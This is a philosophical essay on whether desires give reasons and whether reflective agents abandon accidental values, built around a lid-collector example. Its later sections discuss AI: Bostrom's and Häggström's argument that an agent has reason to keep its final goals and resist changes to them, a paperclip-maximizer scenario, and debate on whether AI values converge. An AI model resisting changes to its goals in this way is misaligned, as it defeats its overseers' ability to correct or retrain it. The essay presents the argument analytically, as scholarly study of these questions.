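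Heathwood thinks that desire is part of pleasure, which might seem to put him on Sobel's side. On his view, to enjoy an experience is to have it while wanting to be having it. A perfume may smell pleasant at first and sickening an hour later, even though the smell is the same, because the person no longer wants to be smelling it. He also argues that liking consists of awareness and desire, since people can want something they are unaware of but can't like it. A similar account of pain would make a desire part of the agony that Parfit says gives everyone a reason.

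Yet Heathwood denies none of Parfit's premises. He agrees with Parfit that future desires don't count as desires in the subjectivist's sense, and adds that a thing can give a reason even if one of its parts doesn't. Suppose knowledge is good for its own sake, so that people have a reason to acquire it. Knowing something requires that it be true, but it doesn't follow that people have a reason to make things true. In the same way, enjoyment may give a reason even if the desire that is part of it doesn't.

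Sobel finds this hard to accept. If two people taste the same chocolate and only one of them wants the taste, only that person has a reason to eat more. According to Heathwood, nothing about the taste makes it right to want it. The desire then seems to provide the whole reason, and the taste is just what the desire happens to be for. This seems right about chocolate, and Heathwood's comparison with knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty, because whether chocolate is worth eating depends on whether the person wants its taste, while the truth of a belief doesn't depend on the believer's attitudes.

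### Deriving the desire to avoid agony

Smith denies the second premise. He thinks that a fully informed and rational person would want to avoid future agony, because this desire follows from others that any such person has. A fully rational person can believe things for good reasons and can satisfy their desires. These capacities can conflict, as when someone believes something because they want it to be true. Smith argues that the two are fully compatible only in someone who also has certain terminal desires, including a desire not to interfere with the use of these capacities, now or in the future. Agony would interfere with their use, so the person would want to avoid it as a means to satisfying that desire.

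Parfit considers arguments that fully rational people would want to avoid agony. He objects that "fully rational" is ambiguous. If it means wanting what there is reason to want, subjectivists can't appeal to it. If it means deliberating by the right procedure, people can be fully rational whatever they care about, "except perhaps for the few desires without which we could not even be agents." Smith replies that Parfit confuses the claims subjectivists start from with the claims they can derive. A subjectivist may begin with only procedure and coherence and still conclude that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

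This is a fair reply to Parfit's charge that subjectivists can't make such a claim at all, but Smith's argument seems to give the wrong explanation. In *Responses*, Parfit considers the suggestion that people have a reason to want to avoid agony because this desire would make their desires more coherent. He thinks their reason is that they would be having sensations they intensely dislike. The same objection applies to Smith's account, on which people have a reason to avoid agony because it stops them from thinking and acting well. Smith suggests that this effect distinguishes agony from mere pain. But if a drug kept a patient's reasoning perfectly clear while surgeons operated on him without anaesthetic, Smith's argument would give him no reason to avoid the operation, though he would surely have one.

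### Denying that everyone has a reason

The remaining option for subjectivists is to deny the first premise. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) holds that future agony only sometimes gives people present reasons. He imagines being a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self, but he says he doesn't care at all. Shemmer observes that people differ greatly in how much weight they give their futures, and that we don't think most of them are irrational.

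Shemmer also rejects Sobel's transfer principle. Sobel argues that people last through time, so their future concerns are as much theirs as their present ones. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years will be his too, but that this gives him no reason to celebrate it today. If he learned that he would one day lose his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, Sobel's principle would give him a reason now to help his future self make money, even if that life did not appeal to him. It would likewise give someone who expected to become a miser a reason to start saving now. Sobel admits that cases in which present values oppose future ones need more discussion.

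Yet Shemmer thinks people should consult more than what they feel like at the moment, because they often misjudge what they really care about. In his example, Ilya, who is 20, is planning a road trip and knows that his friends will urge him to drive too fast. Under their influence, he will underestimate how much he still cares about avoiding an accident. He therefore adopts a policy of treating future agony as an important reason, and makes the policy hard to overturn, like a constitution. This explains why future agony seems to have authority over us even when we feel like ignoring it. But that authority comes from what Ilya really cares about now, so someone who truly didn't care about the future would have no reason to adopt the policy.

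Sharon Street also denies the first premise. According to Shemmer, she thinks most people care about avoiding future agony and wrongly generalize from their own case.

Parfit died in 2017, before Shemmer's paper appeared, but he had already explained in *Responses* that the case of the person who doesn't care about future agony isn't his main objection. He asks us to remember being burnt or whipped. If subjectivism is true, what we remember gives us no reason to want to avoid such pain again, even if everyone does want to avoid it. Parfit thinks subjectivists have no good explanation of why it doesn't. He adds that if facts about agony can't give anyone a reason to care, nothing can, and in that sense nothing matters.

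This version of the objection is better because it doesn't require us to judge anyone strange. Subjectivists can still answer that things matter because they matter to people, and that nobody needs a reason to hate agony. Parfit similarly thinks that nobody has a reason to dislike a sensation. He disagrees with subjectivists about whether people have a reason to want to avoid a state that they know they would dislike.

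### From agony to jar lids

Even if the Agony Argument succeeds, it shows only that some reasons don't depend on present desires. Someone could accept this and still hold that the lid-saver's desire gives her a reason to save lids. Against this mixed view, Parfit offers what he calls the All or Nothing Argument, in which he imagines a well-informed man who wants to be in agony for its own sake. If all informed terminal desires gave reasons, this man would have a reason to cause himself agony, which Parfit thinks is impossible. Since Parfit also holds that either all such desires give reasons or none do, he concludes that none do.

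It isn't clear why either all desires must give reasons or none can. A defender of the mixed view could say that a desire gives a reason only if the person won't dislike what they get. This would rule out the man's desire for agony, since he will hate it once it starts, but not the woman's desire to save lids, since she won't hate having them.

Heathwood sets out a more general argument that doesn't depend on agony. If every reason came from a desire, there would be no reason for the terminal desires on which the others rest, and it is hard to see how desires with no justification could justify anything else. Parfit says desire-based theories are "built on sand." Sobel answers that Parfit can't object to groundless attitudes in general, because Parfit thinks that liking a taste gives people a reason to seek it, even though they have no reason to like it. Heathwood can reply that the reason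 comes from the enjoyment, which is a good state to be in, and not from the liking alone.

Parfit could make the same reply about lids, but the woman's enjoyment gives her a reason to want lids only as a means to that enjoyment. She has a reason to want them for their own sake only if something about the lids themselves is worth wanting. If nothing is, her desire fails his test even if she enjoys every lid.

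## Whether being an agent commits one to certain ends

Parfit asks whether anything about the lids makes them worth wanting. Some philosophers try to do without this question. They doubt, as Hume did, that we can discover by reason that an object is worth wanting, but they agree with Parfit that reason requires everyone to have certain ends. They look for these ends by asking what a person must already value or want in order to act for reasons at all.

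This view is called constitutivism because it derives norms from what is constitutive of being an agent. Many of its defenders follow Kant. Markovits and Walden (2018), in *Kantian Constructivism*, place these Kantians between Humeans and "dogmatic" rationalists. Kantians agree with Humeans that reason governs how we deliberate about our ends rather than simply supplying a list of good ones, but they deny that morality has authority only over people who happen to care about it. Parfit allowed that there might be a few desires without which nobody could be an agent, and constitutivists hope to derive substantial norms from those few.

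### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard thinks the means-end norm depends on there being required ends, and in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she tried to supply one. She starts from a difference between people and other animals. A cat that wants a bird goes after it, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard then argues roughly as follows.

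1. Once a person has asked this question, she can't act on the desire unless she endorses it.
2. She endorses or rejects it in the light of a practical identity, which is a description under which she values herself, such as mother, nurse or collector.
3. She could give up almost any of these identities, but she needs some. Without them she would have no reasons, and a reflective creature can't act without reasons.
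4. She has this need because she is human. So if she takes any of her identities to give her reasons, she must think it matters whether creatures like her live up to their identities.
5. She must therefore value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose ends for reasons.

Suppose the lid-saver wonders why she should drive across town for a box of lids, and answers that she is a collector. If she then asks why a collector's aims matter, Korsgaard thinks she can say only that the lids matter to her, because nothing has value independently of anyone's valuing it. By acting on that answer, she treats herself as someone whose concerns are worth serving.

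The obvious objection to the Kantian argument is that a source of value need not be valuable itself. Markovits and Walden, discussing Rae Langton's criticisms of the argument, point out that infection makes penicillin valuable although nobody values infection. They also ask why it would be irrational, in the thin sense that Kantians allow themselves, to take each of one's ends to be valuable in itself.

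In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) answers that she doesn't need the general claim about sources of value. People show that they value a person by treating that person's interests as worth promoting. If the lid-saver pursues lids only because they interest her, she is already treating her own interests this way. This answers the penicillin example well, since we don't promote the interests of an infection. It has less force against a collector who believes that lids are valuable regardless of who cares about them. To persuade this collector, Korsgaard would first have to refute her belief about lids, and Parfit would say that beliefs of this kind are sometimes true.

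Even if the lid-saver must value her own humanity, it doesn't follow that she must value her sister's. Consistency requires her to grant that her sister's humanity gives her sister reasons, but the two women's reasons might still be opposed. Korsgaard accepts this, and tries to supply the missing step by arguing that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. She thinks we can't help treating other people's demands as reasons, just as we can't hear a language we know as mere noise. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realizes that he would resent it and would think his tormentor obliged to stop. Since he and the stranger are both just people, he must admit that he is obliged to stop too.

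But people can understand a demand and give it no weight, as most of us do when an advertiser tells us to hurry. The coherent Caligula could say that he would hate being tormented but wouldn't think his tormentor had any reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks nobody manages to see himself and others this way. That may be true of human beings, but then the last step of her argument relies on human psychology, not on what anyone must accept in order to act.

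### Why my valuing something gives me a reason

Julia Markovits defends a related argument in *Moral Reason* (2014). She starts from something close to Williams's view of reasons, so a Humean can't reject her first premise as easily as Parfit's. *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel 2016) divides the argument into four steps.

1. Whatever a person values after reasoning well gives that person a reason.
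2. She has to explain why her valuing has this effect.
3. She can't adequately explain it by saying that her valuing gives reasons to her, while other people's valuing gives reasons only to them.
4. The one coherent explanation is that what she values matters because she matters. Other people matter in the same way, so what they rationally value gives her reasons as well.

The second step is meant to rule out a set of unrelated facts, such as that someone who values eating pomegranates has a reason to eat them, and that someone who values playing Parcheesi has a reason to play it. Markovits thinks it would be arbitrary and dogmatic to stop at such facts. She considers whether happiness could explain why all our ends matter, but some people value things that don't reduce to happiness. *Moral Reason*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions her example of a theoretical physicist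 who pursues knowledge even though it harms his own well-being. If only happiness mattered, the physicist's end would be worthless.

Sobel thinks the argument fails at the third step, because Humeans already have a unified explanation. They can say that anyone who rationally values something has a reason to get it. This is a single principle that applies to everyone equally. It implies that the lid-saver has a reason to get lids and that a neighbour who loves stamps has a reason to get stamps, but not that she has any reason to help him with his stamps.

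According to Sobel, Markovits says only that she suspects we can't recognize a reason as someone's own unless we also see some value in it that counts for everyone. That suspicion isn't enough to show that the lid-saver is incoherent. Markovits also argues that a person who cared only about stamps would lack humility, since she would be dismissing most other people's sense of what is valuable. Sobel agrees that this is a fault in a collector who thinks that only her own enthusiasms create value for everyone. But a collector who thinks that each person's enthusiasms give that person reasons isn't dismissing other people's sense of what is valuable.

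Markovits could complain that this principle only restates what she wanted explained. Saying that valuing always works like that doesn't do much to explain why valuing lids gives the woman a reason to get them. The complaint is fair, but we can also ask why anything should follow from the fact that the woman matters. Each side has to stop explaining somewhere, and it isn't incoherent to stop where the Humean does.

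Markovits presumes that everyone's ends matter equally unless we find some error in how a person arrived at them. She treats this as a rule of procedure because it doesn't favour any particular end. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that this presumption is at least as disputable as the moral conclusion she wants to reach, and that a sceptic about morality would be unlikely to accept it.

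### Smith's ideal agent

Smith starts with the more basic idea of an agent, a being that has desires, forms beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts on both. Magpies and great white sharks are agents in this sense. Smith borrows from Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that lives well off its host, and we can say so without admiring parasites. Smith thinks we can likewise rank agents from best to worst by how well they do what agents do, without assuming anything about morality.

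The agent at the top is ideal. He robustly does what he has most reason to do, meaning that he would still have done it if things had gone somewhat differently. Smith begins with a Humean version of this agent, whose desires are unified and who knows how to satisfy them. Smith first adds self-control. A person might pinch himself whenever he is about to act against his own judgment of what he has most reason to do, so that the pain makes him follow that judgment. He would then do what he has reason to do more reliably than someone without this remedy. A Humean can accept this addition.

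Smith thinks the Humean agent still faces two threats. One is his own earlier self. Suppose a young man wants never to leave his village, so he signs away everything he will ever earn to make sure he stays. At forty he longs to travel but can't afford to. The other threat is that other agents may get in his way. A Humean can stipulate that the ideal agent's desires never clash over time, and that other people want what he wants, are too weak to stop him, or live too far away to interfere. But then the agent's success depends on these conditions continuing to hold.

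Smith's solution is to give the ideal agent two more terminal desires. This agent wants all agents, including himself in the future, to have the capacities to learn how to satisfy their desires and to satisfy them. He also wants not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, except where satisfying a person's desire would itself mean interfering with someone. Smith adds that an agent who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism. This makes non-interference more reliable, because an agent whose desire not to interfere fails still has a reason not to interfere, and he can use self-control to act on it.

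Every possible ideal agent has these two desires, so everyone has the reasons that come from them, whatever else they want. Smith takes these to be moral reasons, and calls an act wrong if there is a decisive reason of this kind against it. This gives him part of the convergence he failed to establish in 1994. Even the coherent Caligula is now open to criticism, because he can't get what he wants without wrecking other people's ability to live as they choose.

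Smith's view that a man must care about strangers to be good at being an agent may seem odd. The man's desire not to interfere with his neighbours protects only them. His own safety depends on their desire not to interfere with him, and he would be just as safe if they had that desire and he didn't. Smith can answer that he is looking for one standard for all agents. If lacking the desire were no fault in this man, it would be no fault in his neighbours either, and they would have no reason to control themselves when they felt like robbing him.

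That seems right if we are choosing a standard for a whole community. But a Humean can ask why we should choose a theory of reasons partly by how dependably ideal agents would act on the reasons it gives them. Perhaps some of the reasons people really have are hard to act on, and an agent who succeeds is partly lucky. Smith treats both robustness and simplicity as marks of a better theory, and he argues that his theory is as simple as the Humean one and more robust. He postpones the argument that no third theory does better. He also accepts that the two required desires are vague, and that people may need to agree on social rules to settle what counts as interfering.

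### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objects to all arguments of this sort. The rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but they give no reason to move it that way to someone who doesn't care about playing chess. Enoch suggests that the same is true of agency. He imagines someone who accepts that agents must have a certain aim and replies that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) restates the objection in two premises. The first is that the nature of agency explains our reasons only if we cannot escape being agents of the relevant kind. The second is that we can escape, by being shmagents.

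Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess. A person who stops playing chess to consider whether the game is worthwhile is no longer making moves in it, but he is still acting and weighing reasons. Asking whether he should be an agent also involves weighing reasons, so he can't ask it from outside agency. Even someone deciding whether to kill himself, and so to stop being an agent for good, is using his agency to decide. Creatures indifferent to reasons could exist, but they couldn't challenge anyone to provide one. If such a creature happened to utter Enoch's question, Ferrero thinks we should be no more troubled than if a trained parrot had recited it.

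Enoch also suggested that a person might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero answers that someone held at gunpoint can go through the motions of chess without really playing, but that nobody can merely pretend to act, because going through the motions is itself something a person does on purpose.

Enoch later replied, in a passage Leffler quotes, that people's being unable to help doing something doesn't show that they should do it. Leffler thinks this misses Ferrero's point. Ferrero uses the inescapability of agency only to show that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to become an agent. Constitutivists can then explain the authority of agency's norms in some other way. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that they don't need to show that there is any reason to be an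 agent, since the nature of agency could still give reasons to those who are agents. Similarly, there may be no reason to have toes, but a man who has them has a reason not to drop a hammer on his foot.

These replies deal well with a challenger who rejects agency altogether, but less well with one who accepts it and doubts that it involves very much. Leffler reports Evan Tiffany's suggestion that inescapable agency is too thin to support demanding norms. Leffler answers that this begs the question, because constitutivists think that agency involves a great deal from the start. But Caligula deliberates, chooses means and could ask Enoch's question as clearly as anyone. If he can do all this without valuing humanity or caring about other people's capacities, then neither is part of the agency he can't escape.

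Korsgaard has to say that Caligula is committed to valuing humanity without realizing it. Smith can concede that Caligula lacks the required desires, because on Smith's theory they belong only to an ideal agent. Enoch can then ask why Caligula should care about being a good agent, when a tapeworm has no reason to regret being a poor parasite. Smith can reply that what people have reason to do is what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. Asking for a reason to follow this standard is then asking for a reason to do what one has reason to do. This reply answers the question for anyone who already accepts Smith's account of reasons, but a Humean who defines the ideal counterpart without the two extra desires can use the same reply to defend a different standard.

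### What an agent may still want

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the lid-saver may keep her desire. But she would be rationally required to have at least one other end, which would limit what she does to get lids. She couldn't trick a child out of his collection or empty her neighbour's pantry. On Smith's view, she also shouldn't sell her house for a warehouse of lids if that would leave her unable to pursue anything else she came to want. If she wanted only lids, she could be criticized for lacking the other end, and she could meet that criticism by coming to care about people as well.

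Smith now says that, beyond our reasons to help and not interfere, we have reason to do whatever we want. How we live is up to us, "based on whatever intrinsic desires we happen to find ourselves with", and ideal agents may live in very different ways. He thinks he was wrong in 1994 to insist that reasons outside morality must not be arbitrary. He could still object that the desire for lids is isolated, but his argument from agency gives him no new objection to it.

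Markovits's argument even gives some support to keeping the lids. If what the woman rationally values matters because she matters, then her nephew has some reason not to take the collection to the dump. Constructivists do require that a preference first survive rational scrutiny, so Markovits and Walden write that June's liking a smelly shoe isn't enough by itself to give her a reason to keep it. But this scrutiny tests whether her attitudes are coherent, not whether shoes are worth having, and a coherent person who respects others can be fond of an old shoe. Similarly, under Korsgaard's test, the lid-saver could stop thinking of herself as a collector, but valuing her humanity doesn't require her to.

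The coherent Caligula can't keep his end by pursuing it more considerately, because it consists in other people's suffering. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is a less clear case. In Parfit's version, he arranges on Monday an agony that he will want to escape on Tuesday, so on Smith's view he lacks a desire he ought to have, not to interfere with his later self. Markovits would say that he must care about that later self as he must care about anyone. Sobel objects that this makes a person's reason to avoid his own future agony no more personal than his reason to spare a stranger, when most of us think it makes sense to try harder to avoid our own. Neither Smith nor Markovits criticizes the man for distinguishing Tuesdays from other days. If he still thought, while in agony on Tuesday, that he had chosen the right day, Smith would find it much harder to say whose wishes he had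 thwarted.

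## Which views predict that a reflective agent drops accidental values

Smith and Markovits can both criticize a man who arranges agony for his later self, but their criticism is not a prediction that he would change if he thought about it for long enough. An irrational desire can survive reflection, since many smokers agree that their craving makes no sense and have it anyway. Reflection can also remove a desire that had nothing wrong with it, as when a man loses his love of chess by thinking about it too much.

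Whether the lid-saver would stop wanting lids if she reflected on how she came to want them depends on much more than whether her desire is at fault.

### Four steps from a fault to a change

Suppose there is something wrong with her desire. To conclude that reflection would end it, we need four more claims:

1. She notices the fault.
2. Noticing it moves her to want lids less, or to want to be rid of the desire.
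3. She can change the desire.
4. Nothing she wants more tells against changing it.

Any of these could be false. She may never ask herself why she wants lids. She may decide that they are worthless and go on wanting them without being troubled. She may try to stop wanting them and fail, as the claustrophobic man fails to stop being afraid. Or she may be able to stop but refuse, because without the desire she would let her collection go.

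Müller and Cannon list similar possibilities for artificial agents, which Häggström (2021) discusses in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but never do it. It might reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at ethics, and so would give up a goal like making as many paperclips as possible. Häggström agrees that it could reflect on its goals, but expects it to revise them rarely. He rules out a machine revising its goals without acting on the revision, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. A person, however, might sincerely renounce a desire and still act on it, as the lid-saver would if she gave up saving lids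 but still found herself rinsing one.

### What each view predicts about the lid-saver

The table applies the main views to her case. Realism about reasons is the view that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone happens to want. The table divides it into a version on which enough intelligence reveals what is worth wanting and a version without this claim. The table leaves out whether she can change her desires, because that depends on her psychology and not on any theory of reasons.

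| View | Is there a fault to notice? | Would noticing it move her? | What might tell against changing? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Humean | Not in the desire itself, but it may cost too much | Yes, if she cares about the cost | How much she wants lids | She keeps the desire unless it costs more than it is worth to her |
| Humean with informed deliberation | Only if thinking clearly about the facts would end the desire | The thinking itself would weaken the desire | She may prefer not to do the thinking | Depends on her psychology |
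| Coherence | Yes, the desire is isolated from her others | Only if she tends towards unity or cares about it | A strong desire for lids favours finding a principle for them | She drops lids or starts saving corks too |
| Agency | Not in wanting lids, but perhaps in lacking concern for people | Only if she cares about this failing or tends to correct it | Concern for people may get in the way of collecting | She may keep the desire, within limits |
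| Realism, if intelligence reveals reasons | Yes, if lids are not worth wanting, and she will see it if she is intelligent enough | Only if seeing it motivates her | She may still want lids more than she wants to change | She drops the desire if she is moved enough |
| Realism without that claim | Yes, if lids are not worth wanting, but she may never see it | Only if she sees it and this motivates her | The same | None, unless we know where her thinking starts |

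Requiring informed deliberation doesn't lead a Humean to predict more than this. Brandt's test concerns what would happen to the agent's desire if she repeatedly brought the facts to mind, and she might not choose to do that. If she foresees that a month of reminders would end her interest in lids, her present desire gives her a reason to avoid the reminders.

The table doesn't mention the factory. If a realist expects her to give up lids, it is because lids aren't worth wanting, and the realist would expect the same of a woman who had loved lids since childhood. So even the view most favourable to the prediction doesn't imply that reflective agents drop accidental values because those values are accidental. They would do that only if they cared where their values came from or, as Schechter suggests, treated a value's origin as evidence about whether it is fitting.

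### When she would remove the wish

We can illustrate the strict Humean's prediction with numbers. Suppose the lid-saver expects that keeping her wish for lids would get her 500 more of them and take 200 hours. She values each hour at 2 units, so she would give up 400 units of time. If a lid is worth *v* units to her now, keeping the wish is worth 500*v* − 400. We can count removing it as 0, since she would get no more lids and keep her hours. Judged by her present desires, she does better to keep the wish if *v* is more than 400/500, or 0.8, and to remove it if *v* is less.

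Keeping the wish leaves her 100 units ahead if a lid is worth 1 unit to her, but 150 units behind if a lid is worth only half a unit. This assumes that she will keep spending the hours for as long as she wants lids, as Hubin's Amelia keeps wasting effort on her mother. With perfect self-control, she could keep the wish and stop acting on it when the lids weren't worth her time.

Removing a desire may also take effort. If it would take her 30 hours, worth 60 units, she should do it only if a lid is worth less than 340/500, or 0.68 units. If a lid is worth between 0.68 and 0.8 units, she would rather not have the desire, but removing it isn't worth the effort.

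These sums don't depend on how she came to want lids, so a woman who had always loved them should make the same choice given the same figures. The history matters only if the lid-saver minds it. Suppose she dislikes having desires left over from old jobs, and would give up 150 units to be free of this one. By keeping the desire she then gives up 550 units in all, so she should keep it only if a lid is worth more than 1.1 units. A Humean can therefore predict that some reflective people will drop accidental values, but only because they already want not to have them.

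It also matters that she decides using her present desires. If she used the desires she would have after the change, lids would be worth nothing, and removing the wish would always save her 400 units. By that method she should also stop loving her sister, since visits take time and she wouldn't miss them once she stopped caring.

### Reasons to preserve a final goal

Using one's present desires in this way generally favours keeping them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents are more likely to achieve their present final goals if they still have those goals later, so they have a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its plans whenever it learns of better means. When the woman wanted lids only for the money, she had no reason to protect that desire against news of the factory's closing.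 Now that she wants them for their own sake, she has some reason to avoid anything that would make her stop wanting them.

Häggström describes how this might work in a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and it will usually make more of them by keeping its goal. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked him why an intelligent machine couldn't appeal to some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its final goal, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what his opponents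 deny.

Bostrom allows for several exceptions. An agent may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to trade. It may change a goal because others care what its goals are. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine offers the paperclip maker 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it will adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The paperclip maker accepts because that way there will be more paperclips. An agent may also delete part of its goals if that part takes up a lot of storage and will rarely affect what it does.

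The remaining exception covers agents with goals about their own goals. Someone may want to become a person moved by compassion, or one who doesn't cling to values left over from an old job. This is the only exception in which a value's accidental origin could itself be the agent's reason for dropping it, but the agent must already have the goal of not keeping such values.

People also seem less protective of their final goals than this argument suggests. Bostrom thinks this may often be because they don't know exactly what their goals are. He also points out that people sometimes change their values on purpose. A woman who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake. She may want to become someone who loves in this way, or want the experience of being a parent and accept the change that comes with it.

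In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about means and ends. In one of their examples, simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. She never has a goal and fails to do what it requires that day. A critic replies that her decision not to press the button is irrational, because she still wants the wall blue when she makes it and keeping her goal is a necessary means to that.

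I think the critic is right if Marian wants the wall to end up blue whether or not she will still care. If she wants to paint it only for as long as she feels like painting, she loses nothing by letting the goal go. Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals also applies to the lid-saver. If she wants lids only while she has a taste for them, the 500 lids she would miss don't count against removing the wish. She might then remove it just to save the 200 hours, unless she expected to enjoy the collecting. In any case, the paper makes a modest claim. It accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and it doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals.

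### Why Parfit's realism need not predict agreement

Parfit, a realist about reasons, hoped that people would come to agree about what is worth wanting. Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012) quotes his worry that if many people would still deeply disagree with us in ideal conditions, we could hardly believe that we recognize normative truths and they don't. "How could we be so special?" Parfit asked. He therefore tried to show that people's beliefs would not conflict so deeply in those conditions. But he accepted that there could be beings who reasoned just as well as we do and still disagreed with us.

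Chappell thinks Parfit's realism doesn't depend on the hope of agreement. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly intelligence, from substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could be as intelligent as possible and still want something crazy.

Chappell pictures the possible sets of beliefs as a spider's web with many clusters rather than a single centre. Each cluster is a fully coherent outlook that its holders can defend. Everyone starts somewhere on the web and, by reasoning, moves along a strand towards greater coherence, and so towards one of the clusters. The truth is in one of these clusters, but no outwardly visible feature distinguishes that cluster from the coherent but false ones. From most starting points, a person might reason flawlessly and never reach it.

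If this is right, the lid-saver could become far more intelligent and still believe that lids are worth having. She might make her beliefs more coherent by adopting the general view that every well-made object is worth keeping. Chappell would say she had made no procedural mistake, although she might be wrong about what is worth wanting.

Sharon Street compares realists who are confident in their own views to people who insist, without any independent evidence, that they have won the lottery. Chappell answers that we know a lottery gives every ticket the same chance, but have no reason to think every possible view about pain is equally likely to be true. He also imagines someone who takes every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow. We can't argue this person out of it without using our own standards of evidence, but few of us trust those standards any less as a result.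 Chappell accepts that we are lucky if we have the right starting points, but denies that this makes our beliefs unreliable. His defence lets realists keep their confidence, but they must give up the prediction that intelligence alone would lead others to agree with them.

Other realists think reasoning lets people grasp new truths about value, as it does in mathematics, and doesn't merely make their beliefs more coherent. On this view, if lids aren't worth wanting, a sufficiently intelligent lid-saver would see that. Chappell replies that false views about what is possible or necessary may be incoherent, whereas false moral views don't seem to be. Smith's Shinger and Shcanlon illustrate the difficulty because they reason equally well from different premises.

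Even if intelligence revealed what is worth wanting, the lid-saver would still have to care about that to give up the desire to save lids. Häggström similarly argues that we can expect every sufficiently intelligent agent to act morally only if there is an objective morality, such agents can learn what it is, and this knowledge makes them act on it. He calls this combination a "Tall Order", and philosophers dispute each part of it.

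### Whether reflection has one result

Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about what someone would want after ideal reflection, as we have so far assumed there is for the lid-saver. He considers the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value, and asks who decides what counts as idealizing.

Even if a person is given all the facts, the order in which she learns them may affect what she ends up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. The facts don't settle whether her ideal self should read it.

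We could choose the method of reflection based on the agent's present attitudes, but those may conflict, and she might be wrong about which method to trust. If we use her idealized attitudes instead, we need to know how to idealize them, which was the original question. We could also look for a method that she would approve of after using it, but a method that brainwashed her might pass that test.

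The lid-saver might spend a year with an archivist who loves old packaging and then a year working in a hospice, or do the two in the opposite order. One order might leave her devoted to lids, while the other might lead her to give them away. Unless something makes one order the right one, the claim that she would drop the desire on reflection may be true for one order and false for the other.

Carlsmith grants that different kinds of reflection may still lead to many of the same values. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. If nearly every plausible idealized version of the lid-saver lost interest in lids, we could predict that she would lose interest on reflection. But we would have to learn this from facts about her, because we couldn't infer it from the idea of reflection alone.

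Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the question to whole societies. It argues that we shouldn't expect most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, to come to understand what is good and be motivated to promote it. People today may agree partly because they have reflected so little. More reflection could drive them apart, just as two walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Someone who thinks that reflection tends towards the truth would reject the comparison.

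The more detailed argument has separate cases for moral realism and its denial. If there is no objective moral truth, reflection leaves too many questions open for everyone to reach the same answer. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted only to maximize happiness, might disagree about which experiences were best. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if realism is true, but the correct view might then seem alien to most people, and they might not act on it. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests; otherwise, they may learn the truth and ignore it. The lid-saver, for example, might refuse to read an essay on the worthlessness of lids, or she might read it, agree, and keep collecting them.

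Some work from 2026 is more hopeful, provided that some form of objective morality is true. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points to evidence that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions when they have the same evidence and reason in the same way. It suggests that an AI capable of open reflection might come to share some of these conclusions if there are universal moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) finds a decent chance that humans and AI would agree if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, but says this is not certain, because how anyone discovers them is still an open question. The evidence about cultures comes from people who share a human psychology, so we can learn little from it about minds with a different psychology.

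The AI researcher davidad argues from the behaviour of existing language models. In *Dialogue*, davidad proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it is to be good. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad adds that such systems are probably "in the right basin", but does not claim that they are flawless. A basin here is a region of starting points from which reflection leads to the same endpoint. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, notes that there might be one endpoint for all agents, a moderate number, or almost as many as there are possible goals. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may simply have started close to us, and their good behaviour fits any of these possibilities.

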